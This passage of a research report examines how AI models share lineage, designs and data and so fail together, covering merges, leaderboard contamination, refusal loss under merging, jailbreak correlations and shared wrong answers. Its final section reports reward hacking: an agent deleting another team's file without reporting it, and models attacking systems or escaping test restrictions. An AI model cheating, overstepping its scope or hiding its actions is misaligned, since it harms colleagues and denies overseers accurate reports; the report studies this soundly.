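It happened again with Turdus, a model whose author acknowledged the contamination. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every 7-billion-weight model ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared contaminated. Most of those listed were merges that used Turdus, and some were merges of such merges. Hugging Face flagged them.

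Several parents of a merge could be contaminated at once. *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* describes how two popular fine-tuning datasets contained questions from one of the leaderboard's tests, and models trained on either dataset could be merged together. Averaging keeps changes that the parents share, so the merged model would keep much of their advantage on that test. People also chose parents by their leaderboard scores, which made contaminated models more likely to be chosen.

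The evidence is limited because participants often inferred contamination from a model's ancestry, which doesn't establish how much of it survived each merge. One person in xxyyy123's discussion compared Mistral-7B with its best fine-tune on each test. The fine-tunes scored 35.3 points higher on a maths test and 30.6 higher on a test of common misconceptions, but only 1.1 higher on a broad test of knowledge. Leaked questions could explain this pattern, but so could legitimate training on similar maths problems.

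Hugging Face asked people to tag merges and hid them from its Open LLM Leaderboard by default. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 called this unfair to merges. Some uploaders left the tag out, as fblgit complained in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*. Hugging Face later replaced the tests with harder ones. Its announcement, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, said one reason was contamination and another was that models now matched typical human scores on some of the tests.

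The small models in these chains descended from one base, Mistral-7B, and their makers had selected them with the same few tests. The leaderboard still looked varied because new names and makers reached the top every few days. Merges were a small share of Hugging Face's models but held a disproportionate share of its most visible positions. Raffel and colleagues cite a separate finding that merged language models on the site often become more popular than their parents.

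### Merging inside laboratories

AI developers also merge models during their own training. According to Raffel and colleagues, Cohere made Command A by merging models specialized in different tasks and languages, and used merging again for Aya Vision, a model that handles images. Crisostomi's blog post *Model Merging* reports that ByteDance found merging useful during pretraining.

Merging of this kind has little effect on the number of lineages, because the developer would probably have released one model either way. But it can let more people help make that model. For INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, 30 independent organisations provided computers on three continents. Each group of computers trained its own copy, and the copies were regularly merged to produce the single set of weights that everyone downloads.

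### Which traits survive a merge

Kozodoi and colleagues measured how merging affects a model's refusal of harmful requests. For each of three sizes of Qwen3.5, they trained five specialists, one each for maths, coding, following instructions, working in several languages, and refusing harmful requests. They merged all five and counted how often the merged model refused requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. They repeated this with specialists trained for eight different lengths of time. The table gives the best refusal rate each method reached.

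| Merging method | 0.8 billion weights | 2 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 8.5% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 10.0% | 30.5% | 50.0% |
| DARE with TIES | 23.5% | 45.5% | 61.5% |
| TIES | 24.0% | 36.0% | 68.5% |

Plain averaging did worst at every size, as expected, since it reduces the safety specialist's change to a fifth of its strength. Kozodoi and colleagues think refusal depends on a concentrated change to the weights, which TIES and DARE preserve better.

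A harmful trait in a single parent may fade or survive in the same way. Averaging one compromised model with four sound ones could weaken the flaw, but a developer who uses TIES to preserve the parents' skills could preserve the flaw too. This extrapolates from refusals in one model family, and a hidden trait might behave differently. The table also suggests a more immediate risk that people who merge a carefully trained assistant with several specialists may lose much of its safety training without noticing.

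Running the parent models separately would take more compute than running the merged model, but it would let an operator compare their answers. In the 150-model jailbreak experiment, two models with the same base but different safety data had a failure correlation of 0.558, which makes the pair equivalent to about 1.3 independent models, compared with one if they were merged.

Merging does not fix a flaw in the base model that fine-tuning left unchanged in every parent. The flaw is in the base weights, W₀, which the merged model includes in full, and the scales adjust only the changes that fine-tuning made.

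## Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3: separate training on shared designs and web data

A developer that runs its own pretraining doesn't inherit another model's weights, but it can still copy the other model's design and train on much of the same text. For example, Moonshot trained its own weights for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, but took most of the design from DeepSeek-V3, published about seven months earlier.

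### What Moonshot copied

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model's design. Most of its layers use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to 8 of 256 small networks, called experts. One further expert in each of these layers processes every token. The model therefore uses only a small part of its weights on any one token, so it takes much less computation to train and run than its size suggests.

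The router scores how well each expert suits a token:

score = sigmoid(u · e)

Here u is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, e is a list the model learned for the expert, and the sigmoid function converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the rest would go unused. DeepSeek therefore adds a bias to each score when it picks the top 8. After every training step, it lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

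Moonshot also copied DeepSeek's compressed attention, called multi-head latent attention. Attention lets a model use earlier parts of a text. Each layer has many attention heads, and for every earlier token an ordinary model stores two lists of numbers per head, a key that helps the head find relevant tokens and a value that holds the information to retrieve. With DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads and 128 numbers per list, that would be 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek-V3 instead stores 576, about 57 times fewer. It can rebuild the keys and values from 512 of them, and the other 64 record the token's position.

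Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), compares the two designs.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Width of each layer | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |
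| Optimizer | AdamW | MuonClip |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.5 trillion |

Kimi K2 and Rakuten AI 3.0 have the same layer count and width as DeepSeek-V3, but Kimi K2 was pretrained separately.

Shaowei Liu, a Moonshot engineer, wrote in a post that the company tested many alternatives to DeepSeek-V3's design in small experiments before training K2, and stayed close to that design because none did better. Moonshot was already taking a risk with a new optimizer and a larger model, and it didn't want to add an unproven design just to be different. Firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model have the same incentive, since each can do best by using the tool that everyone else uses.

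### What Moonshot changed

Moonshot adjusted the design to get a better model that takes about as much computation to run. In its small-scale tests, choosing 8 experts from 384 instead of 256 reached the same error with about 13 percent less computation. Halving the attention heads from 128 to 64 made the model slightly less accurate, but with 128 heads, K2 would have needed 83 percent more computation to process a text of 128,000 tokens.

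The bigger changes were in training. Moonshot and DeepSeek used different optimizers, the procedures that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights. DeepSeek used AdamW, which sets the size of each weight's change separately. Moonshot used a version of Muon, which treats a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the change across its directions. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, models trained with Muon had learned substantially more from the same amount of text than models trained with AdamW.

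Muon made attention scores, which determine how much one token draws on another, grow too large. In a mid-sized test model, they quickly passed 1,000, which can destabilise training. One common remedy rescales the keys, but it doesn't work with compressed attention, which never fully rebuilds the keys when the model is in use. Moonshot's remedy checks the largest score, S, in each head after every step. If S is above 100, it shrinks the weights that produce that head's scores, which multiplies the scores by 100/S. For example, if S is 400, it can halve both of the quantities that are multiplied to give the score, which brings the score down to 100. With this method, K2 completed its pretraining without any sudden jumps in error.

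### Other models with the same design

Mistral also adopted DeepSeek-V3's design for Mistral Large 3, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. That model has 675 billion weights, and Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* states that the company trained it from scratch. The Russian bank Sber took inspiration from DeepSeek-V3 for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, which has 702 billion weights. The model uses a mixture of experts and compressed attention, and Sber trains it to predict several tokens at once, as DeepSeek does. Sber pretrained the model on its own data.

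*GLM-5* (2026) reports that when Z.ai combined compressed attention with Muon, it did worse in tests than an older method in which groups of heads share keys and values. Z.ai closed the gap by changing how Muon updates the attention matrices, and the attention scores then stayed stable without Moonshot's remedy. Z.ai also used a third fewer heads, because DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit a particular Nvidia chip.

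According to Liu, both DeepSeek and Moonshot found that the router in the first layer spread tokens unevenly among the experts. Moonshot therefore left experts out of that layer. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) attributes part of this imbalance to the optimizer.

These cases support the worry that a popular design spreads its weaknesses, because several companies had to deal with the same ones. But the weaknesses wasted computation or threatened the training run, so engineers noticed and fixed them. The cases are not evidence that models with the same design give the same wrong answers. A flaw that affected only rare inputs would be harder to notice, and developers could copy it for years.

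### Designs in 2026

The leading open models no longer resemble DeepSeek-V3 as closely as they did. The layer counts in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* show that the models differ most in how they handle earlier text.

| Model | Released in 2026 | How its layers handle earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June | 48 keep a running summary (Mamba-2), 12 use ordinary attention |
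| MiniMax M3 | June | 57 use MiniMax's own sparse attention, 3 use full attention |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July | 55 look only at recent tokens, 11 at the whole text |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July | 69 keep a running summary (Kimi Delta Attention), 24 use compressed attention |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | August | 48 keep a running summary (Gated DeltaNet), 16 use ordinary attention |
| Hy4 770B (Tencent) | November | 78 use compressed attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention |

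A running summary has a fixed size, so memory use doesn't grow with the text, but the model must overwrite old information. Sparse attention keeps a record of all earlier tokens and looks up only some of them. Sber has also changed its design, and *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* mixes compressed attention with Gated DeltaNet.

A model that departs from a common design takes extra work to support. Software for running models relies on assumptions about their structure, and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 broke most of those assumptions. LMSYS had to work with Moonshot and Nvidia to support the model on the day of its release. A small developer without such partners has good reason to choose a design that existing software can run.

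Companies still copy individual parts. DeepSeek Sparse Attention uses a small component called an indexer to choose which earlier tokens the main attention can see. Raschka lists the design in Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash and in models from Z.ai, Tencent and Mistral. He writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot adopted it in November 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, where it replaced the attention in 24 of K3's 93 layers. Upstage's 250-billion-weight Solar model and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, in turn, both use Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention.

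A shared part could in principle create a shared weakness. The indexer in K3.1 Pro selects at most 2,048 tokens at a time, about 0.2 percent of a million-token text. If it leaves out an important warning, the layers that rely on it can't use that warning at that step. An attacker might learn to write text that indexers tend to skip or favour. But each developer trains its own indexer, so text that works on one may not work on others.

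### How a published design helps new developers

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out the research and failed experiments that led to the design. A developer that copies the design avoids much of this extra cost but still trains its own weights.

Raschka's gallery includes a German-English base model from July 2026 that uses Nemotron 3 Nano's design unchanged. Its makers trained it on 26.68 trillion tokens and fully documented the data. They could focus on the German text because Nvidia had already done the design work.

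Published designs probably matter less to companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which had pretrained models before and would likely have done so again anyway. DeepSeek's report may have saved them time and reduced their risk without changing the number of lineages. But a tested design could determine whether a newcomer can afford a pretraining run.

It is harder to estimate how much a shared design makes models fail together. The 150-model jailbreak experiment can't isolate this effect because all its models had the same design.

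### Common Crawl and the datasets made from it

Developers who pretrain their models separately often use much of the same text. A large part of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since the late 2000s. It regularly publishes a new snapshot of billions of pages, free for anyone to download. Most of the raw material is menus, advertising, spam and duplicates, so developers filter it heavily before training.

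Several groups have published filtered versions that other developers can use directly:

| Dataset | Approximate size | How its makers filtered Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (Hugging Face) | 15 trillion tokens | Rules remove low-quality English pages, and software removes near-duplicates within each of 96 snapshots |
| FineWeb-Edu (Hugging Face) | 1.3 trillion tokens | A classifier keeps the FineWeb pages it rates as most educational |
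| DCLM-Baseline (a university and industry group) | 4 trillion tokens | After rules and deduplication, a classifier keeps roughly the top tenth of documents |
| Nemotron-CC (Nvidia) | 6.3 trillion tokens | Several classifiers sort pages by quality, and a language model rewrites some of them |

When developers disclose their training data, most of it usually comes from Common Crawl. Meta drew 82 percent of the training text for its first Llama model from Common Crawl. It filtered 67 percent itself and took the other 15 percent from C4, an older filtered dataset. Ai2 used DCLM-Baseline, which is also filtered from Common Crawl, for about 95 percent of the main pretraining mix for OLMo 2.

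Two datasets from the same archive can contain different pages. Suppose two developers each keep the tenth of Common Crawl that their filter ranks highest. They would keep the same pages if their filters gave the same rankings, but would share only a tenth of them if the rankings were unrelated. Real filters fall somewhere in between. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives higher scores to pages that resemble school material, while DCLM's gives higher scores to text that resembles chatbot answers and Reddit explanations. Different pages can also repeat the same facts and mistakes, so counting shared pages would understate how much the datasets have in common.

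DeepSeek and Moonshot haven't published enough detail to show how much text DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 share. DeepSeek reports that its training data had a higher proportion of maths and programming than its previous model's, and covered more languages, but it doesn't name its sources. Moonshot divides its data into web text, code, maths and knowledge, but doesn't give their sizes or sources. Both companies may have crawled the web themselves as well as using Common Crawl, but separate crawls of the public web would pick up many of the same pages.

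### Tokenizers

A tokenizer is software that splits text into tokens, and its list of possible tokens is the model's vocabulary. Developers sometimes reuse another company's tokenizer. Raschka describes a research model from November 2026 that combines a Qwen3 design with DeepSeek V4's tokenizer.

Matching vocabulary sizes can be evidence, but not proof, that developers shared a tokenizer. Olala v1.0 Mini has 151,936 entries, the same number as a model built on Qwen2.5-Coder, and two developers are unlikely to arrive at that number separately. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Meituan's latest LongCat model both have 163,840 entries, but this match is weaker evidence because that number is 160 × 1,024, a convenient size for computer hardware.

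DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer has tokens that combine punctuation with a line break, which can bias the model's answer when a multi-line prompt doesn't end with a line break. DeepSeek reduced the problem by randomly splitting some of these tokens during training. A developer who copied the tokenizer but missed that step could end up with the same bias, even with a different model design and different training data.

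### Text that other models wrote or chose

Good human writing is in limited supply, so developers increasingly have language models rewrite it. Moonshot tested this on an early version of K2. Accuracy on a test of factual questions was 23.8 percent after training ten times on the same encyclopedia text and 28.9 percent after training once on each of ten rewritten versions. For the final model, Moonshot rewrote each large collection of text at most twice. It also turned maths documents into study notes and checked that rewritten passages kept their meaning.

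Moonshot doesn't name the model that did the rewriting. If several companies used the same one, its errors and tendencies could reach all their models, even if each company started from different documents. Checking that a rewritten passage keeps its meaning would catch many factual errors but not a consistent slant in style or emphasis. The amount of synthetic text can be large. Sber reports using about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens for GigaChat, and a Mistral model wrote about 1.9 trillion of Nemotron-CC's tokens.

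Models also influence which human-written pages remain in a dataset. Hugging Face trained FineWeb-Edu's classifier on ratings from a Llama 3 model. The examples of good text used to train DCLM's classifier included instruction data written largely by GPT-4. A developer who uses either dataset therefore relies partly on another model's output to select pages. Filtering pages for quality is much less targeted, though, than the selection that passed traits to other lineages in the experiments on subliminal learning.

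Developers can also share post-training data. Two companies' separately pretrained models could become more alike if both are trained on the same public safety examples, such as those in Tülu 3.

### Whether separate models learn the same internal picture

Some researchers have suggested that capable models will become alike whatever their design and data. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which concerns representations, the lists of numbers into which a model turns its inputs. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, the hypothesis holds that as models grow and improve, their representations converge on the statistical structure of the world, even when one model processes text and another images.

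Two models' numbers can't be compared directly, because each may arrange them differently. Researchers instead check whether the models place the same inputs close together. One measure, neighbour overlap, finds the inputs nearest to a given one in each model and counts how many are the same. If 4 of the 10 nearest match, the overlap is 0.4. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), looks at all the inputs together:

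CKA = (K · L) / (|K| |L|)

K is a table showing how similar the first model's representations are for each pair of inputs, and L is the same table for the second model. Both are adjusted so that each row and column averages zero. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. Like the cosine similarity in the Solar Open dispute, it can be high for reasons unrelated to the question.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) retested the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, after correcting similarity scores for chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* that neighbour overlap still grew with model size after this correction, but the growth in CKA largely disappeared. Larger models therefore seem to agree more on which inputs are close neighbours, but there is much less evidence that their overall arrangements of inputs converge. Shi and colleagues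 add that the kinds of similarity that appear reliably across separate training runs depend on the training procedure and objective.

A test on language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights suggests that design explains part of the similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), models with random weights had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, while trained models had 0.612. If learning were the main cause of the similarity, the trained models should have scored higher. Even an untrained model probably represents sentences that share many words similarly, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that two models have learned the same things.

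The trained models were alike mostly in how they processed the input, before they settled on an answer. They were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. But similar representations don't imply the same wrong answer, and the study found that the models' later processing differed, so the similarity doesn't show that the models would miss one another's mistakes.

The name "Platonic" also implies more than these measurements can establish. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest interpretation, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data. If most developers train on the same web, their models could agree because they learned its mistakes as well as its facts. Comparing representations can't show whether two models share a fact or a mistake, because they may look equally similar in either case.

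## Do separately trained models make the same mistakes? Evidence from 349 models

We can tell whether two models make the same mistakes by comparing their answers, but not from similarities in their internal representations. Kim and colleagues compared answers from hundreds of models and found that even models with no known connection often choose the same wrong answer. Researchers disagree about how much of this agreement comes from the models and how much from the questions.

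### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm, which publish each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice exam questions. As before, the measure is how often two models pick the same wrong option on questions that both miss. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

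| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | usually 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 42% | 60% |
| Pairs that agree more than chance | 100% | 97.5% |

Far fewer than 349 of the Hugging Face models were trained separately. Kim and colleagues started with the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard and kept those with usable data, including at most five from any one person who fine-tunes other people's models. Many of the 349 are still fine-tunes and merges. In the researchers' list, 156 models have the Qwen2 architecture label and 108 have the Llama label, which together make up about three quarters of the sample. Helm is a better test of separate training because its models come from 15 companies, although most of these companies have several models in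 the sample.

Agreement on wrong answers can also expose unannounced connections between models. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of questions, or roughly 3,000. They chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Both are closed, so outsiders can't compare their weights.

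### What predicts agreement

To find out which pairs agree most, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts agreement from the features of a pair. For the Hugging Face models, its main terms are

predicted agreement = 0.398 + 0.066D + 0.076A + 0.014x + 0.013y + 0.023xy

D is 1 if the two models have the same developer, and A is 1 if they have the same architecture label; both are 0 otherwise. The models' accuracies, x and y, are measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The full regression also includes the models' sizes and a few other features.

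| Pair of models | Predicted agreement on wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different developers and labels | 40% |
| Average accuracy, same developer only | 46% |
| Average accuracy, same label only | 47% |
| Average accuracy, same developer and label | 54% |
| Both one standard deviation above average, nothing shared | 45% |
| Both two standard deviations above average, nothing shared | 54% |

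According to the formula, two very accurate models with different developers and labels agree about as much as two average models with the same developer and label. Few models in the sample are that accurate, so the last row is partly an extrapolation. Accuracy mattered even more on Helm, where a shared developer added only 2 percentage points to agreement. Predicted agreement there rose from 60 percent for two models of average accuracy to 74 percent for two models one standard deviation above average.

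Sharing a developer or a label also raises agreement less than whatever all the models have in common. Two average Hugging Face models that share neither agree 40 percent of the time, 27 points above chance. Sharing both adds 14 points.

The regression leaves about two thirds of the variation between Hugging Face pairs unexplained. Its tiny standard errors probably understate the uncertainty, because they appear to treat the 60,726 pairs as independent even though each model is in 348 of them.

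### What an architecture label reveals about shared weights

The architecture label names the code that software needs to run a model. As with Rakuten AI 3.0, a matching label doesn't prove that two models share an ancestor. In this sample, "LlamaForCausalLM" covers Meta's Llama models, Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi, the Chinese Yi-1.5 models and an early DeepSeek model. "Qwen2ForCausalLM" covers Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models of many sizes, which probably come from several pretraining runs.

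Models with the same weights can also have different labels. The sample includes InternLM2.5-20B, a Chinese model with its own label, and a copy of it converted to the Llama format. Four fine-tunes of Microsoft's Phi-3-medium are labeled Mistral, while the original is labeled Phi-3. "openbuddy-qwen2.5llamaify-14b" is labeled Llama, though it evidently comes from Qwen.

The 7.6-point effect of a shared label is therefore an average over pairs with the same weights and pairs with only a similar design. The effect of shared weights alone is probably larger. Kim and colleagues could have estimated it by using tags or the weights to trace each model to its pretraining run, then comparing pairs from the same run with pairs from different runs.

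### Easy questions, hard questions and tempting answers

Jo and colleagues argue that judging whether models agree too often requires a baseline, an assumption about how often independent models would agree, and that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. The simplest baseline uses only the models' accuracy.

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Two models each have a 90 percent chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 50 percent chance on a hard one. On any given question, knowing one model's result doesn't help predict the other's. Each model is right 70 percent of the time, so the expected agreement under the simple baseline, counting questions both get right or both get wrong, is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent. But the models match on 82 percent of the easy questions and 50 percent of the hard ones, an average of 66 percent. The chance-corrected score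 is (0.66 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.19, even though the models are independent on each question. With a baseline that treats easy and hard questions separately, the expected agreement would be 66 percent and the score would be 0.

Tempting wrong options can explain why two models choose the same wrong answer, which difficulty of this kind doesn't. Suppose that models that miss a four-option question pick the same tempting answer 80 percent of the time and each of the other two wrong answers 10 percent of the time. When two independent models both miss the question, they would then give the same wrong answer 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66 percent of the time, more than the average on Helm.

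Jo and colleagues adjusted for both effects with a method from educational testing:

probability of a correct response = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how much ability matters for that item, and Φ converts the result to a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counts as hard to reject. They subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and checked whether the differences were correlated. As the first section described, this removed much of the apparent correlation.

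But an item may be hard for every model because they all learned the same mistake from the web. If so, adjusting for difficulty removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

The estimates of difficulty also depend on which models are in the sample. This is why the correlation between OpenAI's models disappeared when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone. The same happened with 40 random forests, simple models made of many decision trees, that predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their errors seemed related only after the researchers added other types of model to the sample.

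They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. A baseline that gave every model its own probability of success on every question, for example, could match the data perfectly and leave no correlation to explain. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance what a baseline should explain. Someone studying whether ancestry causes shared errors would want a baseline that accounts for question difficulty but not for the effects of common weights and data.

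### Which findings survive

The link between related models and similar errors holds up best after accounting for question difficulty. When Jo and colleagues allowed models to have two kinds of ability instead of one, the Hugging Face models formed two clusters. These clusters broadly matched the models' families and contributors, and neither overall accuracy nor skill in particular subjects explained them well. All the models had answered the same questions, so difficulty alone is unlikely to produce such groups. The 150-model jailbreak experiment also supports the link, since adjusting for difficulty widened the gap between models from one pretraining run and models from separate runs.

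The Helm results are harder to interpret. A single scale of ability describes those models well, which could mean that they are independent or that they are too alike for the method to detect what they share. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data aren't enough to tell which.

The least secure finding is that accurate models make more similar errors. Accurate models get the straightforward questions right, so more of their errors may involve tempting options. Some may not be errors at all. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and the leaderboard will mark both wrong. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. But according to Jo and colleagues, Goel's measure adjusts for accuracy and not for the difficulty of individual questions.

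When models fail together, the damage is the same whatever the cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Using a model from another lineage can help with inherited errors, but it may not help much with questions that mislead every model.

### When one model marks or teaches another

Shared errors make a model a poor substitute for an answer key. Suppose a model acting as judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and misses the same 20 that the judge misses. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20, the judge marks those 12 errors as correct and gives the weaker model a score of 72 instead of 60. If the models swap roles, the weaker one also gives the stronger one 72, instead of 80, so the scores alone would not show which model was better.

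Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves and overrated less accurate ones, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture. Kim and colleagues recommend checking a judge's marks against known answers for each model it will assess.

In an experiment with nine judges, Goel and colleagues found a similar preference for models that resemble the judge. They also trained stronger models on examples labeled by weaker ones. The stronger model improved more when the two models' mistakes had been less similar before training, because the weaker model could then supply knowledge that the stronger one lacked. Some researchers hope to use weaker, trusted models to help supervise more capable ones. This result suggests that a smaller model from the same family would be a poor choice of supervisor, even if it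 is accurate.

### Twenty firms, five or six chances

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market. They had 20 models from five companies score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20 percent got none.

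If firms with the same 25 percent interview rate decided independently, an applicant would have about a 20 percent chance of being rejected by all of them if they applied to five or six, because 0.75^5.6 ≈ 0.2. By this measure, the 20 firms offered fewer than six independent chances. Some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case rejecting them everywhere would not be a mistake.

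When the simulation allowed each firm to hire only one person, firms did best if they used the newest model from each company. These models' rankings were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

### Forecasts and prediction markets

Exam questions have fixed answers that models may have seen in training, so forecasting questions are a useful comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares probability estimates from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. By the effective-number formula, the three models amount to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro's figure of 1.3 is the most the formula gives for any number of models with the same average correlation.

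These correlations are less striking than they look. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error includes the same outcome, which makes the errors correlate.

Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters choose probabilities at random around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. They know nothing about the events or each other's forecasts. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is

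0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

That correlation is higher than any Spiro found, even though the two forecasters share no bias. The correlation does correctly imply that averaging their forecasts would help little, because neither forecaster has useful information.

All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common mistake. Much of their error was also avoidable, since the combined forecast of Metaculus users had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. Some of the events had happened before the models were trained, but the average correlation was about the same after Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models probably already knew.

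The models in Spiro's study are old by the standards of late 2026, and all three are closed. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM families. Each had to choose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. They also ran the same model several times. A model's answers can vary between runs because the software picks words partly at random.

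| Agents | Error correlation | Effective number, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, average | 0.68 | 1.42 |
| Copies of Mistral | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| Copies of Llama | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Models from different families | 0.40 | 2.19 |

The figure of 2.19 assumes ten agents from ten different families. If the ten agents were spread as evenly as possible over the study's four families, some pairs would be copies of the same model, and the effective number would be about 2.0.

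In a simulated market, ten copies of Llama bet on the answers. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy, a difference that could be due to chance. Using 40 copies did not improve accuracy.

Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation between copies to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In an 8-billion-weight Tülu model, the correlation rose from 0.56 before this training to 0.80 after it, and in a 70-billion-weight version it rose from 0.47 to 0.75. Preference training therefore makes a model repeat its own errors more consistently, but the researchers compared each model only with itself at this stage, so the result doesn't show that models from different developers become more alike. The choice of questions may have inflated all the correlations, since models can learn common misconceptions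 from the same web pages.

### Whether wrong answers predict cheating

Wrong answers on exams mostly reflect what a model knows, but someone worried about misalignment wants to know whether models share dispositions. One disposition researchers can measure is cheating, or reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to appear successful without doing the task properly. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites August research by Anthropic, which found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

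In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report doing so.

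| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's two Gemini models cheat at rates that differ almost eightfold, so models from the same developer don't necessarily have a similar tendency to cheat. In Kim and colleagues' data, though, models from the same developer tended to make slightly more similar errors. The Gemini models belong to different generations, and we can't tell from the rates alone which change in training made the difference.

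The developer may still matter, since OpenAI and Anthropic produced the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. InternetUA also reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. All three companies pretrain their own models, so separate pretraining probably does little by itself to prevent cheating. Developers can independently end up with similarly high rates if they all reward models for passing tests and do too little to discourage shortcuts.

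Earlier cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggest that training methods have a strong influence. The institute counted a model as cheating if it broke a rule or went outside the permitted scope. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not just on its capability. The models also cheated in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet for answers, while Claude models got around the restrictions of their test environment.

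An average cheating rate doesn't show whether two models cheat in the same scenarios. Two models that each cheat in 8 percent of runs might do so in the same two scenarios or in entirely different ones. A developer who wants one model to catch another's cheating needs to know the results for each scenario and whether the checking model recognises a shortcut that it would have taken itself.

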